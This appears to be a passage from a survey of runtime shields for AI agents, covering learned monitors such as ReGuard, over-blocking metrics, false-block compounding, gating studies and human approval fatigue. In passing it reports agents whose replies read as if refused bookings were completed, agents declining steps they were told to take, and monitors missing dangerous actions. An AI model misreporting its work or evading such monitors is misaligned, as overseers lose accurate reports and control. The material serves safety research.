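ProbGuard gives a PAC bound for the learned chain. Keeping the chain's prediction error below 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the household task. A weaker bound that covers only the prediction needs 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving tests. The experiments used 30 runs for each scenario, so the bounds don't apply to the reported results. Even with enough data, they would guarantee only that the predictions are accurate for the agent that produced the runs, not that a warned agent changes course in time.

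### A learned monitor with a way out

*From Refusal to Recovery*, which Pandya, Bland and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, starts from the case in which refusing is itself dangerous. A car heading for an obstacle needs a steering command, so blocking the wrong one is not enough. Their system, ReGuard, therefore learns a monitor and a fallback policy together. When the monitor predicts that a proposed action would make failure unavoidable, ReGuard replaces it with one from the fallback policy.

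The method needs a simulator that measures the distance ℓ(s) between a state s and failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. A negative value means that failure has occurred. A language model with about 1 billion parameters learns to estimate how close the agent will come to failure after action a, even if it then tries as hard as it can to avoid it:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′) }.

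Here z is the text the agent has seen so far, s′ and z′ are the next state and text, and γ is a number just below 1. The minimum keeps the smallest distance along the way, so later safe states can't make up for a crash. The monitor accepts actions with a positive Q, and the fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q. The situations from which some action has a non-negative Q correspond to the winning region of a safety game, but a neural network estimates this region from experience, whereas the game's algorithm computes it exactly.

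In a simulation where the agent steers a car past obstacles using text descriptions, Pandya and colleagues let each guardrail drive by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained with another model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

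ReGuard came fairly close to the version that had exact positions, but it still failed in almost one run in five. Its monitor overestimated the fallback policy's ability to recover. It correctly identified 99 percent of the actions from which the policy could recover, but only 56 percent of those from which it could not.

The same guardrail also helped three language models drive the car more successfully, without being retrained for each one. A monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would cause a crash helped little, even when Pandya and colleagues combined it with a good recovery policy. It usually intervened too late for the recovery to work, as the one-step check did for the car near the cliff.

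In an online shop, the agent could remove at most five items from a cart and had to bring the total below $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters succeeded with five. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard received the correct steering action and only had to persuade the driver to take it. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 percent when the driver ignored advice that didn't sound urgent.

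ReGuard has no proven limit on its risk, because the theory behind it describes an ideal monitor that the trained network only approximates. It can learn from long texts for which nobody has written down predicates or possible outcomes, but it needs a simulator that reliably shows when harm occurs. Pandya and colleagues note that many tasks for software agents have no such simulator yet. They also train each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure, so a new rule requires retraining.

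## How much helpfulness does over-blocking cost?

A shield over-blocks when it stops an action that would have been safe in the real environment. How much helpfulness is lost depends on what the agent can do instead. It may find another way at once, or the whole task may fail. Researchers measure over-blocking in several ways, so a shield that looks strict by one measure can look harmless by another.

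### Measures that can disagree

In the reservation game, the agent has 100 in its account and a seller may raise a quoted price by up to 20, so the shield allows reservations only at quotes up to 80. If quotes are whole numbers from 1 to 100, it forbids reservations at 20 percent of them. The shield never blocks an agent that buys items for about 30, but it always blocks one that buys items for about 90. Some of these blocks are mistaken, because the seller would have kept the price. The task can still succeed if another seller quotes 80 or less.

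| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions forbidden | State-action pairs that the shield rules out | How often an agent needs them |
| Intervention rate | Blocked or changed proposals per 100 executed actions | Whether the interventions were right |
| False-block rate | Blocked harmless calls as a share of all harmless calls | How many calls a task takes and what happens after a block |
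| Task success | Completed tasks | Which blocks made a difference |

The share of actions a shield forbids can greatly overstate how much helpfulness is lost. One shield that Baheri and Wei tested ruled out 80 percent of all pairs, yet their careful agent still succeeded in 99 percent of episodes.

The intervention rate depends on the agent as much as on the shield. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked tool calls against a policy written in the proof assistant Lean. When refusals came without an explanation, a 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 different actions, because it kept repeating calls. With explanations and the same policy, it made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions.

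False blocks and task success can rise together. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a guard for a coding agent refused too much in 19.3 percent of 300 runs, up from none. But the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7 to 35.0 percent, because success also required the agent to handle adversarial steps correctly and do nothing abnormal. By contrast, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that completion of safe tasks closely tracked the false-block rate, rising as false blocks fell. When one guard also received the robot's camera image, its false-block rate fell from 26.8 to 18.1 percent and completion rose from 45.2 to 50.7 percent. A guard has no harm to prevent on safe tasks, so its interventions can only hinder the agent.

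### Small error rates in long tasks

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a firewall that scans the arguments of tool calls for suspicious patterns, such as database commands hidden in a query. It blocked all 48 attacks in their test and 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-block rate of 1.2 percent. If errors were independent, the probability of at least one false block in a task with 50 harmless calls would be

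1 − 0.988⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The table repeats this calculation for two other error rates, both from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a language model decides which actions to block. A quick filter blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real ones. A slower check of the flagged calls reduced this to 0.4 percent.

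| False-block rate | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1.2% | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 8.5% | 59% | 99% | almost 100% |

In practice, false blocks are rarely independent. All six in the Aegis test came from one pattern, which matched ordinary database queries containing "or". That pattern would repeatedly block an agent that writes many such queries, without affecting other agents. A task with 50 calls has 0.6 false blocks on average whether or not they cluster, but if they come in groups of five, only 12 percent of tasks have any.

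The study of task state by Zhang and colleagues allows a rough comparison with the formula. Their gate uses a language model to match each user request to a step in the project. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was wrong in about 2.4 percent of turns. With 44 turns per episode, about two thirds of episodes would contain an error if errors were independent. But the errors lowered the success rate with the gate by 22 percentage points, from 100 to 78 percent, so they either clustered in the same episodes or were often harmless.

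Correcting some false blocks may also help less than expected, because a single remaining false block can disrupt a task. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a second check cleared 23 of 73 wrongly flagged calls, but the share of harmless tasks with a flagged call fell by only 3.9 percentage points, to about a third.

Even with a low false-block rate, most blocks can be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic reports that the full auto mode missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions, while the quick filter alone missed 6.6 percent. If 10 of 10,000 calls were dangerous, auto mode would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless calls, so about five out of six blocks would be mistakes.

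A false block doesn't have to ruin the task. In auto mode, the agent receives the reason its call was blocked and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, a person takes over. If an agent recovers from nine out of ten false blocks, a false-block rate of 1.2 percent per call would make only about 6 percent of 50-call tasks fail, compared with 45 percent if it never recovered.

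### Gates that raise task success

*Reason Less, Verify More* shows how blocking can make an agent more successful. In its airline tasks, the booking tools carry out any well-formed change, even one that the airline's policy forbids. Without blocking checks, 78 percent of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong and produced no error message. Adding four small checks against the current records raised its success rate by about 12 percentage points, and a second test with new runs gave almost the same gain.

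Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 percent. In the other 24 tasks, the change could have been due to chance. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five runs rose from 8 to 26 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though the gates lowered its success rate in three tasks.

Similar gates had no silent damage to prevent in a shop where the tools already rejected forbidden changes. The agent's success rate fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that blocked calls the agent had already corrected.

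Zhang and colleagues also found that the effect of blocking depends on how often the agent breaks rules. Their gate raised a large model's success on airline tasks from 39 to 54 percent, but made no difference to a smaller model that rarely attempted a forbidden change. On PM-Bench, the gate's errors lowered the smaller model's success from 63 to 55 percent. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, about 17 of which were due.

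With Zhang and colleagues' gate in place, most of the remaining failures in the procurement projects were omissions, steps the agent should have carried out but didn't. They traced 68 omissions by the large model. Over-blocking caused 35 of these, about half, because the gate's record wrongly marked a due step as blocked. In 17 others, the agent declined a step it was told to take, and in the remaining 16 it used a wrong code or order number.

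Deliberately corrupting the gate's record reduced success from 98 to 72 percent with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, and to 41 percent with 1.9 errors. A program that compares the record with the written plan could help. The validator tested had no access to the correct answers, but it flagged every episode in which the gate had over-blocked.

Hong and colleagues' checks and the advice in MENTOR also raised success in most of their tests.

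### Blocking every way out of an unsafe state

A shield from a safety game gives no guarantee outside the winning region. If a power line is already overloaded, a rule that allows only actions leading to a safe state can make matters worse by blocking the first steps of a repair that takes several. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in a simulated power grid. A language model had up to eight steps to remove all overloads and could make up to three proposals per step. A gate tested each proposal on a copy of the simulation before allowing or blocking it.

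| The gate allows a proposal if | Episodes with full recovery |
|---|---|
| Always (no gate) | 1 of 21 |
| No line remains overloaded | 0 of 21 |
| The total overload stays about the same or falls (best of four tolerances) | 9 of 21 |
| No new line becomes overloaded | 20 of 21 |
| No new line becomes overloaded, and no overload grows noticeably | 21 of 21 |

The zero follows from the choice of scenarios, since each one needs more than one action. Only 24 of the 600 generated scenarios do. The comparison with no gate is more informative. When the gate rejected a poor proposal, the model had to make another, and this search led it to a full recovery.

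The total overload is a poor criterion because it can fall while the danger grows. If two lines have overloads of 10 each, an action that changes them to 19 and 0.1 lowers the total from 20 to 19.1 but nearly doubles the overload on one line. Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can avoid this kind of error. Some pairs of states are incomparable because each is better than the other in some respect, but a score ranks them anyway.

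The strictest rule could in principle block a recovery that must briefly make one line worse. In tests of 689 recoverable scenarios with two kinds of limits, however, every scenario had a permitted sequence of actions that led to recovery. The method also needs a simulator that predicts the effect of a call, which few office tools offer.

### Four causes and what to do about them

#### Worst-case assumptions

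A shield can over-block even when its model is exactly right. Suppose sellers can raise a price by 20 and make the reservation non-refundable, but only one seller in 100 does so. The shield still has to block reservations above 80.

The designer can accept some risk, but should limit the total over the whole run. An agent that makes 30 such reservations gets trapped at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. The designer can also change the environment, for instance by using only sellers that guarantee their quotes. The shield can then allow quotes up to 100 without giving up its safety guarantee.

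Tools with unknown effects raise the same issue. Sankar and colleagues block general shell commands because their system can't predict what the commands will do. If a guard tries commands out first, as Tether does, its decisions can be based on their actual effects rather than the worst case.

#### A coarse environment model

Here the model allows responses that can't occur in reality. Suppose the designer knows only that prices may rise by up to 50. The shield then allows a reservation only if

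p + 50 ≤ 100, which means p ≤ 50.

The limit falls from 80 to 50. If no real seller adds more than 20, the shield needlessly blocks every quote from 51 to 80.

The designer can fix this by adding the missing detail to the game. If auction sites can add 50 but hotels only 20, the game state can record the type of seller, so that the limit is 50 for auctions and 80 for hotels. The game then needs more states, and the shield is safe only if it identifies the type of seller correctly. Extra detail is worth adding only where it changes a decision that agents often face.

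#### Rules broader than their purpose

The pattern in Aegis was meant to catch attacks on databases but also matched normal queries. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting the affected tools and keeping the pattern active elsewhere. Learned guards make similar mistakes. In *StepGuard* (2026), 134 of 307 false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

A broad rule reduces helpfulness more for some kinds of work than for others. In one test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent overall. For a telecom company whose harmless tasks rarely required changes, it stayed at about 75 percent, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. A designer can narrow such a ban by allowing specific changes that the user has confirmed.

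Designers can find overly broad rules by checking each rule's blocks separately. *Reason Less, Verify More* compared blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the booking eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 |
| Has the agent read the record before changing it? | 90 | 70 |
| Does the change respect the baggage rules? | 42 | 2 |
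| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 |

Because success rose overall, it was easy to miss that the baggage gate was nearly always wrong. *Think Before You Act* (2026) automates part of this audit. It drops a question about a tool if the answers signal a confident violation in more than 10 percent of recorded calls, but this could also remove a good rule that agents often break. Its filter for the check on premature hand-offs to human staff is better founded, because it uses episodes that the agent solved. On airline tasks, the check flagged 26 percent of hand-offs in those episodes, so the researchers switched it off.

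#### Refusals without advice

A correct refusal can also cost a task if the agent doesn't know what to do next. In one airline task from *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five times. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Blocked calls | Denied actions later carried out correctly |
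|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% | – | – |
| Bare refusals | 68.9% | 983 | 34 |
| Refusals with advice | 70.9% | 719 | 48 |

The drop was statistically significant when refusals came without advice, but not when they included it. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance, but agents recovered from significantly more refusals when they got advice.

A program can sometimes correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues searched for small edits that would make blocked calls in the logs permissible, such as refunding the original payment method instead of a different one. They found a provably permitted edit for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically within 2 milliseconds. No agent has yet received these edits during a run.

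A late refusal notice can also mislead the user. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, when the agent learned of a refusal only on the next turn, its reply read as if the work were done for 70 of 86 refused bookings. When the notice arrived in the same turn, none of the replies to 89 refusals did so, though the success rate stayed the same.

Some of a shield's benefit may come simply from giving the agent a second attempt. In *Think Before You Act*, GPT-4.1 improved with real checks but not when asked to reconsider every database change. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, improved as much from reconsidering every change as from the checks. Comparing a shield with a prompt to reconsider every action would help show whether the shield's verdicts matter.

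### Asking a person instead

A shield can also pause the agent and ask a person about a doubtful call. This avoids false blocks if the person knows more than the shield and checks the call carefully, but evidence from coding agents suggests that people often stop checking.

In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and answered its permission prompts. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers may have cared less about a test environment than about their own files. People also approve 97 percent of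 prompts in normal use, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those commands are probably harmless.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they also grew less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. A program that learns from past approvals could therefore count careless clicks as consent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed all actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. If they had to approve each action, some users would face hundreds of prompts per session. At ten seconds each, 200 prompts take more than half an hour.

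Asking users fewer and better questions may help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut approval prompts by 84 percent by letting commands run without approval inside a sandbox, which limits what they can affect. The paper also describes agents that ask users to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual prompts, although plans may also contain more to object to.

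A shield can reserve human review for cases that its model is too coarse to decide. In the reservation game with possible rises of 50, it could allow quotes up to 50 and refer quotes from 51 to 80 to a person, who could check the seller's terms. The guarantee for these reservations then depends on that person's answer. As with refusals, the shield may pause the agent only where doing nothing is safe. Aegis, for example, can suspend an agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer decides.

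### Choosing between two safe shields

Two safe shields may each allow something that the other blocks. If both come from conservative models of the same environment, the designer can combine the models instead of choosing between the shields. Suppose one model correctly limits hotels to adding 20 but allows airlines to add 50. The other correctly limits airlines to adding 10 but allows hotels to add 50. The real environment fits both models, so the designer can build a new one that contains only the responses both allow. Its shield permits everything that either old shield did, with hotel quotes up to 80 and airline quotes up to 90.

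Combining permissions isn't always safe. Saturated shields, for example, may use the same risk budget in different places. The same conflict arises when two agents share an account of 100 but neither agent's shield has access to the other's reservations. If one agent reserves a hotel and the other a train, and each price can rise by 20, the quotes must total at most 60, as with two open reservations by a single agent. The designer could allow 40 for hotels and 20 for trains, or the reverse, but allowing 40 for both would be unsafe because the final prices could total 120. If both shields had access to a shared record of reservations, they could apply the limit of 60 to the sum, and the designer would not have to divide it in advance.

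Without such a record, the choice should depend on the tasks. Suppose that in 100 typical trips, 30 hotels and 10 trains have quotes between 21 and 40. A low train limit blocks 10 reservations, and a low hotel limit blocks 30. But if travellers can find a cheaper hotel in 25 of the 30 cases and never a cheaper train, the low train limit makes 10 trips fail and the low hotel limit only 5. The low hotel limit is then the better choice, even though it blocks more reservations, unless the failed hotel trips matter much more than the failed train trips.

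Such a comparison requires testing the agent that will use the shield, on harmless tasks as well as attacks. Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, compared two guards this way, though neither was safe in the strict sense. Tool-Guard applies fixed checks to a tool call and the database, while Policy-Guard uses a language model that also reads the conversation. The figures are averages over six agents. An agent fails an attack test if it takes a forbidden action or misses the safe outcome. In the combined score, each safely refused attack counts in proportion to the agent's success on matching harmless tasks.

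| Guard | Failures under attack | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| Policy-Guard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard gave slightly better protection on average, but Tool-Guard had the higher combined score for every agent. An agent gets no credit in the combined score for refusing an attack if it fails all the matching harmless tasks. A shop might accept that weighting, but a bank might prefer to compare the two columns separately and give more weight to failures under attack.
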